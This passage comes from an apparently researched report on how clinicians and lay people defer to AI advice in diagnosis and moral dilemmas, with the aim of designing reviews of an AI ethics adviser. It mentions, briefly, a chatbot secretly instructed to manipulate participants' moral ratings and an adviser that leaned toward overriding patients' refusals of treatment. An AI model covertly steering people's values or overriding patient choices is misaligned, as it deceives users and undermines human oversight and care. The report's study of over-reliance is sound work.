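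Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and could also consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians then marked each answer without knowing which group it came from. They marked the differential diagnosis (the list of possible causes), the evidence for and against each possibility, and the proposed next steps.

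| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | -14.0 points (-19.7 to -8.3) |
| Score for top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | -18.3 points (-26.6 to -10.0) |

These figures come from the preprint. The adjusted differences are larger than simple subtraction would give because they come from a statistical model. The second row includes partial credit, so it is not exactly the share of cases that physicians got right. According to the trial registration on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative nine, and a wrong one none.

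The 14-point loss probably understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If the score is an average over all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with unaltered advice, the loss averaged about 28 points on each of the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points per flawed case. These assumptions are rough, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve one recommendation needs the effect per wrong recommendation more than the average.

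The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect these physicians. The training may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further remedy.

### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

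The lower scores in the trial may only reflect the effect of wrong information, since a false statement from a colleague or a textbook would presumably lower scores too. To show automation bias, researchers would need evidence that physicians checked the advice less carefully because a machine had produced it.

The trial can't settle this because both groups got their advice from the same machine. Separating the two explanations would require a control group that receives the same errors, word for word, as the opinion of a human specialist. If scores fell just as far in that group, attributing the advice to a machine would not be the cause of the drop. If they fell further when physicians thought the advice came from ChatGPT, the case for automation bias would be much stronger.

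| Extra control group | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Physicians given the same errors as a human specialist's opinion | Whether people check a machine less than they check a person |
| Physicians given no advice | Whether flawed advice leaves them worse off than working alone |
| Physicians without the 20-hour course, given the same errors | Whether the training helps |

The evidence mildly favours the simpler explanation, that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more readily when they thought it came from a person.

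The right remedy depends on why clinicians accept wrong advice from a computer. Warning them about AI makes sense if they trust machines too much, but it will do little if any plausible falsehood from a respectable source misleads them. In that case, they need a quick way to check claims against the patient's record, and the hospital should also worry about its human consultants' mistakes.

### When taking the advice helps

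Clinicians who never changed their minds would avoid being misled by computer advice, but they would not benefit from it either. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions, received help from GPT-4, and could then revise their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

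At first, only 12% of the physicians answered the triage question correctly, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most of the others wanted an urgent stress test within two or three days. The physicians were willing to take advice, but no group revised its answers without GPT-4, so some of their improvement with GPT-4 could have come from taking a second look. GPT-4 also had a small advantage because it received a written description of a subtle abnormality that the physicians had to find on the heart tracing themselves.

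When the team repeated the prompts in May 2024, the advice had changed. ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, the wrong answer that 62% of the physicians had first chosen. That version could have confirmed the mistake for many physicians who used it to check their answer.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* also reports useful changes of mind among emergency physicians looking for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. After an AI alert, the physicians decided to order a CT scan in about two thirds of the subtle cases they had first missed. Every AI output in the study was correct, so the result can't show how they would have responded to a false alert.

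Access to a good model doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was -4 to +8 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions (a form of under-reliance), but they tested neither explanation.

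The strongest evidence of benefit comes from screening. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 55% of patients when they used AI, compared with 40% without it.

Sánchez suggests that these systems help because their advice is easy to check. The AI marks a spot on an image, and the doctor looks at the spot. When the advice is a whole diagnosis in fluent prose, checking it takes nearly as much reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is plausible. If it is right, AI ethics advisers are less likely to help, because much of their advice is hard to check. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a signed refusal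 exists, but has to work through the whole conflict again to judge whether the advice gives beneficence too much weight.

### How to compute over-reliance and under-reliance

An average score combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. To separate them, a hospital has to sort cases by whether the advice was right and whether the clinician followed it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a study of people comparing faces, names the four possible results: appropriate acceptance, appropriate rejection, over-reliance and under-reliance. The last two are errors, and their rates are:

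over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance rate = right recommendations not followed / all right recommendations

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a trial from Spain published in September 2026, has the counts needed to work these out. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses. The physician could see the suggestions in 140 consultations, chosen at random, but not in the other 120.

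The table counts how often the physician's first-choice diagnosis matched the assistant's suggestion.

| | Suggestion shown | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations in which the assistant was wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Physician gave the same wrong diagnosis | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |
| Consultations in which the assistant was right | 89 | 73 |
| Physician gave the same right diagnosis | 73 (82%) | 47 (64%) |

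When physicians could see the suggestions, the over-reliance rate was 57% (29/51). They failed to match a correct suggestion in 16 of 89 consultations, an under-reliance rate of 18%.

The 57% is misleading on its own, because physicians who never saw the wrong suggestion still made the same mistake 40% of the time. Presumably the cases the assistant got wrong also misled them. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for only about 16 of the 57 points. After statistical adjustment the difference was 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from -3 to +37, so the trial is compatible with either a large effect or none. Most studies of wrong advice can't make this correction because they have no comparison group that works without the advice.

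Cusacovich and colleagues report that physicians matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of all 140 consultations, or 21%. That figure would fall if the assistant made fewer mistakes, even if the physicians checked its suggestions no more carefully. A hospital that wants to know how well its reviewers catch errors should instead divide by the number of wrong recommendations.

Physicians who could see the suggestions made 79 correct first-choice diagnoses, and 73 of these matched a correct suggestion. If the other six all came from the 51 consultations in which the assistant was wrong, physicians overcame its error 12% of the time. The same calculation for physicians who could not see the suggestions gives 14 of 47, or 30%. Seeing a correct suggestion raised the rate of correct first choices by about 18 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by about the same amount. On these figures,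 the assistant would stop improving first-choice accuracy if it were wrong about half of the time. It was wrong in 36% of the consultations in which physicians saw its suggestions. The numbers are small, but the same calculation can be done for any trial that reports these counts.

The assistant improved results on the trial's main measure. After adjustment, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62% without them. The benefit seemed greatest on the hardest cases, and on the easiest ones physicians did about eight points worse with the assistant. However, the team judged difficulty by the unassisted physicians' results, so cases they got wrong by chance counted as hard, which exaggerates the pattern. The paper also lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among its author affiliations.

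Some trials record each person's answer before showing the advice, as Goh, Bunning and colleagues did, so they don't need a comparison group that never sees it. Over-reliance then means changing a right answer to a wrong one. In the face-matching study, when the AI's advice was wrong, people had already made the same mistake in about 26% of cases. Counting those cases as over-reliance would wrongly attribute the mistakes to the advice.

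### Do physicians learn from results that contradict the AI?

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians discover for themselves that a system is faulty after seeing enough patients. They ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

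The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each labelled group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
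|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1: drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2: drug is useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2: drug is useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

By following the label, physicians missed much of the evidence against it. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only three untreated for comparison. Physicians left about 13 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right. Having too few untreated patients can't be the whole explanation, since in the second experiment physicians left about 19 untreated and still thought a useless drug worked moderately well.

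Vinas and colleagues accept that deference may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was unproven, and doctors normally work within classification systems that experts have tested. But the physicians were also wrong about recovery rates they had just observed, and an ethics reviewer doesn't get even that kind of feedback. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability and their feelings about AI in general had no detectable effect on how often they treated patients.

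### What makes over-reliance more likely

In most studies, though not all, inexperience raises the risk of following wrong advice. The least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did worst when the suggestions were wrong, and two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But inexperienced people often gain the most from good advice too. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found that medical students benefited most where their own accuracy was weakest, but did not seem able to tell whether the AI's advice was helpful or misleading.

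Expertise is also specific to a subject. A surgeon with 30 years' experience may have handled very few disputes about a patient's capacity, and so might review an AI's ethical advice more like the inexperienced radiologists than the experienced ones.

Clinicians rely more on computer advice under time pressure. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, time limits made unaided diagnoses worse, but clinicians who had AI advice relied on it and did as well as colleagues without a time limit. This reliance helps when the advice is right, but the result suggests that a rushed reviewer has little protection when the advice is wrong. In the Spanish trial, the assistant seemed to help less when physicians had seen more patients in the previous two hours, but the result was inconclusive.

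Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians agreed with AI more often when it recommended an action than when it only described the situation. In another, displaying the AI's level of certainty improved diagnoses overall, but performance fell when that level was high. Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six, and made it worse in two. Three studies found that explanations led clinicians to accept more wrong advice. These findings are a concern for the use of language models as ethics advisers, because the models that Chandak and colleagues tested gave firm, consistent recommendations even on cases that divided physicians.

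AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, and may become less vigilant if errors are rare. Medical Economics describes a study in which physicians missed errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Three quarters of the 20 participants believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers thought the participants may have become less vigilant because most drafts contained no errors.

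If an ethics adviser gives bad advice once in every 50 cases, a committee that reviews two cases a week will see a bad recommendation about twice a year, after months of sensible ones. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had seen only ten correct suggestions before the errors began.

Whether people see AI advice before or after forming their own judgement probably matters, but the evidence conflicts. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that people deferred more when they saw an AI recommendation first. This happened even among physicians, particularly when a language model's explanation came first. Yet the one study of order in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice first.

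Both findings can be true, because deferring to advice that is usually right raises average accuracy and does harm only when the advice is wrong. Showing the advice first may therefore suit a tool meant to raise average accuracy. But the people who review an ethics adviser's recommendations are there to catch the wrong ones, so the evidence on deference should count for more there.

Asking reviewers how much they trust an adviser is a poor substitute for measuring how often they accept its advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. A reviewer with doubts may still accept a recommendation because it looks plausible or is too hard to check. The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 study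 of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement and gave more weight to correct advice than to incorrect advice. The dermatologists were specialists assessing images in their own field, while the nurses judged short primary care cases.

### Losing skill after regular use

Reviewers need their own judgement to catch an AI's mistakes, and regular use of AI might weaken that judgement. In a literature search, Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this. Budzyń and colleagues studied four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

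Before the AI was introduced, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After it was introduced, the rate fell to 22.4% when they worked without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Detection was lower after exposure to AI even when the researchers adjusted for several factors. The obvious explanation is that the doctors had got used to having the computer search for them. But the study didn't randomise patients, and it covered only three months before and after AI was introduced. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI after it arrived may have been different from the earlier ones, or detection may have changed for an unrelated reason. The result is an early warning that needs a larger study, and it can't show whether the loss lasts.

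It also does not show that ethical judgement would decline in the same way. Spotting a small growth on a moving image depends on sustained visual attention, while an ethics consultation depends on asking questions and reasoning about the answers. The risk is still plausible, because members of a committee that gets used to starting from an adviser's list of considerations will have less practice at drawing up their own, and they need that skill to notice what the adviser left out.

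### Written cases and real patients

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Twelve used fake AI systems whose advice the researchers controlled, and only three used language models. Experiments on over-reliance need wrong advice, but planting dangerous recommendations in real patients' care would be unethical, so most figures for over-reliance come from written cases, images or simulations.

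These figures could be too high for ordinary practice. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases that one group saw, and clinicians would soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong so often. Clinicians in an experiment also can't usually ask the patient another question or consult a colleague, and no patient is harmed if they are wrong. The figures could also be too low, because participants know they are being studied and have time set aside for the task. In ordinary practice, clinicians may be reviewing recommendations at the end of a long shift, after months of approving correct ones.

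Evidence from real care is less alarming, but it measures something different. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that checked whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A computer program could barely distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The paper calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption, but that conclusion is too strong. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly right, physicians who copied them would write much the same notes as physicians who reached the same conclusions themselves. The comparison also doesn't isolate the cases where the chatbot was wrong, which are the only ones that can reveal over-reliance.

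People who review one case at a time can't see some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a system's accuracy across a population. An ethics adviser could likewise override elderly patients far more often than young ones, even though each recommendation looked defensible. Reviewers might approve every recommendation, and only someone who compared them across many patients would see the pattern.

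## Whether people resist bad moral advice

The findings about diagnosis may not carry over to ethics, where a case often has no agreed answer and no later result exposes a mistake. People might resist a computer's advice more firmly on moral questions, because they have their own convictions and many say they don't want moral advice from a machine. Several teams have tested this by giving people moral advice and checking whether their judgments change. Nearly all the participants were members of the public.

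### ChatGPT and the runaway trolley

Most of this research uses two versions of a philosophers' puzzle in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can flip a switch to divert it to a track where it will kill one person instead. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would flip the switch but not push the stranger.

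Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Its first answer was in favor, but when they reworded the question and kept asking, its answers were sometimes for and sometimes against, apparently at random. They then showed each participant one of two dilemmas with one of six ChatGPT answers, telling some that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor".

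Participants' judgments moved towards whichever answer they had read. In the bridge dilemma, the advice changed the majority view. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot made little difference.

The team analysed only the 767 of its 1,851 participants who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. People who remember advice may be those it influenced most, so the effect on all 1,851 was probably smaller. But the 767 are a better comparison for reviewers, who have to read the advice.

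Eighty percent of participants said they would have reached the same verdict without the advice. That figure proves little, since anyone whose own view matched the advice could truthfully say so. The verdicts participants thought they would otherwise have reached are better evidence. Krügel and colleagues had assigned the advice at random, so these verdicts should have been about the same in every group. Instead they differed in the direction of the advice, which means that people had adopted it as their own opinion. Participants were also readier to suspect influence in others, as only 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same without advice.

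*ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers with 1,269 participants, tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were what persuaded people. Everyone faced the bridge dilemma. Some read a recommendation with an argument, and others read only the recommendation.

| ChatGPT's advice | Endorsed the sacrifice after advice in favour | Endorsed it after advice against | Difference |
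|---|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Removing the argument did not weaken the advice. The same was true when participants thought a moral adviser had written it. No group judged the dilemma without advice, so the experiment can't show how far each recommendation moved people from their own view. Most people normally refuse to push the stranger, so the advice in favour of pushing probably accounted for most of the effect.

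### Is advice an escape from the dilemma?

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl did not find that a moral adviser had more influence than a chatbot, or that reasoned advice had more influence than a bare recommendation. Both differences would be expected if people followed advice because they trusted its source or found its arguments persuasive. The researchers suggest instead that advice offers people an easy way out. Both options in the bridge dilemma are terrible, and a recommendation lets someone settle on one without working through the conflict. In the published version, *Justification optional*, they say more cautiously that advice "might" do this.

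The escape theory fits the results, but so do more ordinary explanations. Participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to use the advice, or may not have cared much about a hypothetical trolley problem.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested milder dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. In their first experiment, with 189 people in Britain, GPT-4o wrote advice supporting either the selfish or the generous option. On a 100-point scale, participants who read the selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read the generous advice. It made no detectable difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD.

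In the second experiment, 490 people first chatted with a model set up to give either useful or useless advice. One piece of useless advice, for someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work, was to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from -50 to 50, participants rated the useless version at -33 and the useful one at +38. When the model that had given useless advice then gave sensible-sounding advice about one of the dilemmas, participants moved towards that advice about as much as people who had seen only good advice.

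The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for advice that always favoured the selfish option. One group got good reasons, one got a recommendation padded with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and one got absurd reasons, such as a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels. The padded recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the advice, and the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away. Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between giving good reasons and giving none. The averages are consistent with good reasons adding a few points, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

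These results count against a strong version of the escape theory. Few people are desperate to escape a decision about a laptop, yet a bare recommendation still influenced that decision, and people looking for any way out would not have been put off by the squirrels. Landes and colleagues think people ask whether the advice "seems good enough" and accept it if nothing looks wrong. A reviewer who works like that would reject nonsense, but bad advice from a current language model is more likely to sound fluent and reasonable. Claude, for example, gave Zelenski persuasive cases for two opposite answers about the same blood transfusion.

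### An experiment in which explanations mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people give an answer after hearing others agree on a wrong one. Their 165 participants in Russia judged 18 dilemmas related to the trolley problem. On 12 of these, three of the four groups first heard an answer that most people would reject. One group heard it from six actors posing as participants on a video call. The other two heard it from what they believed was an AI, with one group hearing only the choice and the other also hearing a sentence or two of moral philosophy. The "AI" was a researcher playing recordings of a robotic voice. The fourth group heard no answers.

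The team measured how far each person's answers were from a conforming answer, so a lower score means more conformity. Scores averaged 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers, 1.23 with the AI that also gave reasons and 1.12 with the human majority. The difference between the two AI groups was large (0.8 standard deviations), but the difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority was not statistically significant. In interviews, people who had heard only answers called the AI a "soulless machine" or assumed it needed more training. Those who had also heard reasons tended to think it knew about ethics.

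| Experiment | Participants | Dilemmas per person | How the advice arrived | Effect of adding reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* | 1,269 | 1 | Text | No more influence |
| Landes and colleagues, third experiment | 663 | 1 | Text, after a chat with the model | No detectable difference |
| Venerina and colleagues | 165 | 18 | A robotic voice | Much more influence |

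Repetition may explain the difference. A voice that gives one strange answer after another without reasons starts to seem faulty, and a reference to minimising harm could restore its credibility. Someone who gets a single recommendation has no such pattern to notice. The strangeness of the advice can't fully explain the difference, because most people also reject pushing a stranger off a bridge, yet 77% endorsed it after a recommendation without reasons.

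The Russian result is also the least secure of the three. Each group had only about 40 people, and the description of the conformity score is confusing. Venerina and colleagues took the "predicted" answers from the group that heard no advice and chose scripted answers that contradicted that group, yet they treat closeness to the predicted answers as conformity. The two larger experiments are better evidence of how people respond to a single piece of written advice, which is what an ethics reviewer usually gets. None of the three is evidence that plausible reasons make people harder to mislead.

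Participants answered each question aloud and also on a private form. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, so many people had gone along with the majority only in public. With the AI that gave reasons, 2.6% did. A secret ballot may therefore protect committee members from pressure by their colleagues, but it would probably do much less against an AI's advice, which people seem either to reject openly or to accept sincerely.

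### People who had already made up their minds

Reaching a verdict before reading the advice may not be enough to make a reviewer resist bad advice. In a doctoral dissertation on moral advice, Wolff asked people to decide, gave them advice from an AI or a human, and asked them to decide again. They were much more likely to change their decision when the advice opposed it. AI and human advice had similar effects, and people who found the advice helpful were more likely to switch.

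Some changes in moral judgment may outlast the conversation that prompted them. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the ratings it had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. The ratings it had tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people had any such ratings. Participants rated this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral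 one that had avoided moral topics.

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them, which could explain the result. The neutral conversations can't rule this out, because they concerned acts rated about 5.5 on average, which had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that excluded this explanation, but a chatbot that sometimes argued for a more extreme rating would have been a better test. Unlike the chatbot, an ethics adviser also has no instructions to change anyone's mind. If the effect is real, though, a reviewer who accepts a poor argument about one patient could carry it over to the next.

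### Distrust that doesn't protect

People are much less favourable towards AI moral advisers when researchers ask about them directly. The University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* summarises research in which participants who agreed with an AI's decision still expected to disagree with it in future. In Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, 72.6% of people who had not yet seen any advice on a dilemma said they would prefer a human expert's advice to ChatGPT's.

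People show the same attitude towards end-of-life decisions. Across eight experiments with 5,837 participants, people approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. They also approved less when the AI only recommended withdrawal. There was no such difference for decisions to continue life support or for active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection at the patient's demand. If reviewers share this attitude, they may examine an AI's advice to stop treatment more closely than its advice to continue. That would be unfortunate with an adviser like the early METHAD, which was too inclined to recommend treatment for people who had refused it.

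People can distrust an AI adviser and still be influenced by it, because a trust rating reflects their view of the adviser in general, usually compared with a human, while influence depends on whether a particular recommendation changes their verdict. In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated the human adviser as more reliable than the AI (58 against 51 out of 100), but the two advisers shifted their verdicts equally. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisers more but still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice.

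General distrust also seems to fade once people see a specific answer. When Meincke and colleagues showed other participants both pieces of advice with their sources, only 53.2% preferred the human expert's. With the sources hidden, 46.3% did. Part of the drop to 53.2% may come from the wording, since these two groups said which advice was more useful, not whom they would rather ask.

### Choosing an adviser that disagrees

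People don't always look for an adviser that will confirm what they already think. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from a competing value. The third recommended the opposite option but argued from the person's own values. For example, if someone who puts friendship above achievement were choosing between a friend's birthday party and preparing for work, the third adviser would tell them to stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

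When asked which adviser they would consult on a similar decision, participants chose the third adviser in 40% of cases, the one that matched on both counts in 31%, and the one that matched only on the decision in 29%. With three advisers to choose from, 40% is a modest lead. "Opposite" also means only opposite to what the questionnaire implied, and participants may have wanted something else in a particular dilemma.

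Willingness to hear the other side is a good quality in a reviewer, but Park and colleagues measured which adviser people would ask, not whether they then judged well. Reviewers could find it hard to resist advice expressed in their own moral language. For example, when a competent patient refuses treatment, a clinician who cares most about patient autonomy might reject "treat her because it will do her good" but be tempted by "treat her now so that she can make her own choices later", even though both would override her refusal.

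The preference for the third adviser weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or answering an apology. Participants could also decline all the advisers. They did so in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser, 27% of choices about letting one draft a message for them to review, and 38% of choices about letting one act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is more reliable than the comparisons with drafting, because consulting and acting involved the same six tasks while drafting involved different situations. All the choices were hypothetical.

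Refusal also rose with how strongly people held their values. The third of participants with the weakest priorities rejected consulting any adviser in 5% of choices, compared with 17% for the third with the strongest. For drafting, the figures were 16% and 41%. If clinicians behave similarly, those who choose to use an ethics adviser may have the fewest firm views to weigh against its advice.

### Do the results apply to clinicians?

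A brief search found no trial that gave clinicians or ethicists AI advice on ethical cases and measured whether their verdicts changed. The nearest evidence on ethics experts comes from a pilot study by Meincke and colleagues, in which a panel of academics and clergy compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the ethicist who writes a *New York Times* column. Without knowing which was which, the panel preferred GPT-4's advice in 55.5% of comparisons, but there were too few comparisons to show a real preference. The panel judged usefulness, so the result doesn't show whether the advice would have changed their minds.

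The nearest evidence on clinicians concerns drug doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed two drugs for a series of patients on a computer. AI suggestions strongly influenced their doses, and adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. Neither the doctors' experience nor their attitudes to AI predicted their AI-supported decisions. Whether the explanations influenced them was also unrelated to how useful they said the explanations were. This resembles the pattern among lay people given moral advice, and the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial were also influenced by wrong AI diagnoses.

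Until someone shows otherwise, we can therefore reasonably assume that a recommendation can change a clinician's moral judgement, that labelling it as AI will not prevent this, and that the clinician may not notice. The size of the effect may differ in clinical practice. Krügel's participants had no patient, no colleagues to consult and no responsibility for the outcome, and those in the first experiment were paid $1.25 for about five minutes. A clinician who knows that the law protects a competent refusal has a firm reason to reject advice to override it, whereas the bridge dilemma offers no comparable reason to reject advice.

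The results from lay participants probably apply best to cases without a clear rule, like those on which Chandak and colleagues' physicians disagreed. Landes and colleagues think people may be particularly likely to defer in bioethics, where the details are complex and the outcomes uncertain. The figures of 43 and 54 points are not valid estimates for a hospital committee.

### Over-reliance without an agreed answer

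A hospital can calculate the usual over-reliance rate only if it knows which recommendations are wrong, as it does when the advice breaks a hard constraint or gets the facts wrong. Where reasonable people disagree, over-reliance can instead mean that a verdict depends on arbitrary advice. The measure is a simple subtraction:

swing = share choosing an option after advice for it - share choosing it after advice against it

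In Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's follow-up, the swing was 43 points with arguments and 54 without. This swing is the minimum share of people the advice influenced. If 50% of people follow whatever advice they read and 7% do the opposite, the swing is 43 points, although the advice determined the verdicts of 57%.

A hospital could measure this with written practice cases. Suppose ten reviewers each judge 20 cases in which both options are defensible. For each case, five reviewers chosen at random see advice to treat and the other five see advice not to, which gives 100 verdicts of each kind. If 62 of the verdicts given after advice to treat favour treatment, compared with 41 of those given after advice not to, the difference is 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 35 if the verdicts are independent. Collecting some verdicts without advice would show which kind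 of advice changes verdicts more. If reviewers working alone favour treatment 44% of the time, advice to treat moves them by 18 points and advice not to treat by only three, so the hospital should worry mainly about advice that overrides patients.

A reviewer is right to change her mind when she learns of a relevant consideration she had missed. But if an equally good argument for the other side would have moved her just as far the other way, her verdict depends on which argument she happened to read. Recommendations without arguments make a cleaner test because they contain no new considerations, so any change they cause in her verdict is deference. Deference defeats the purpose of a review, even when the adviser has a good record, because a review is meant to provide a second judgement that doesn't depend on the first.

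A swing of zero doesn't prove that the reviewers are good. A committee that always votes to treat would score zero, and so would one that ignores sound advice. The hospital also needs cases with a clear answer, such as a valid refusal of treatment. Reviewers should reach the right verdict on these cases whatever the adviser recommends.

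## Designing a review that catches bad advice

Reviewers can adopt bad advice without noticing, so telling them to be careful is unlikely to be enough. A hospital can also redesign the review, starting with what reviewers do before they see the advice. Researchers have tested several such changes, but mostly on diagnosis, treatment or simple tasks for members of the public, so their value for ethical advice is largely inferred.

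### Recording a judgement first

An obvious safeguard is to have reviewers write down their own verdict before they see the adviser's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants judged three criminal cases from witness statements that pointed fairly clearly to guilt or innocence. A made-up AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other half saw the assessment first.

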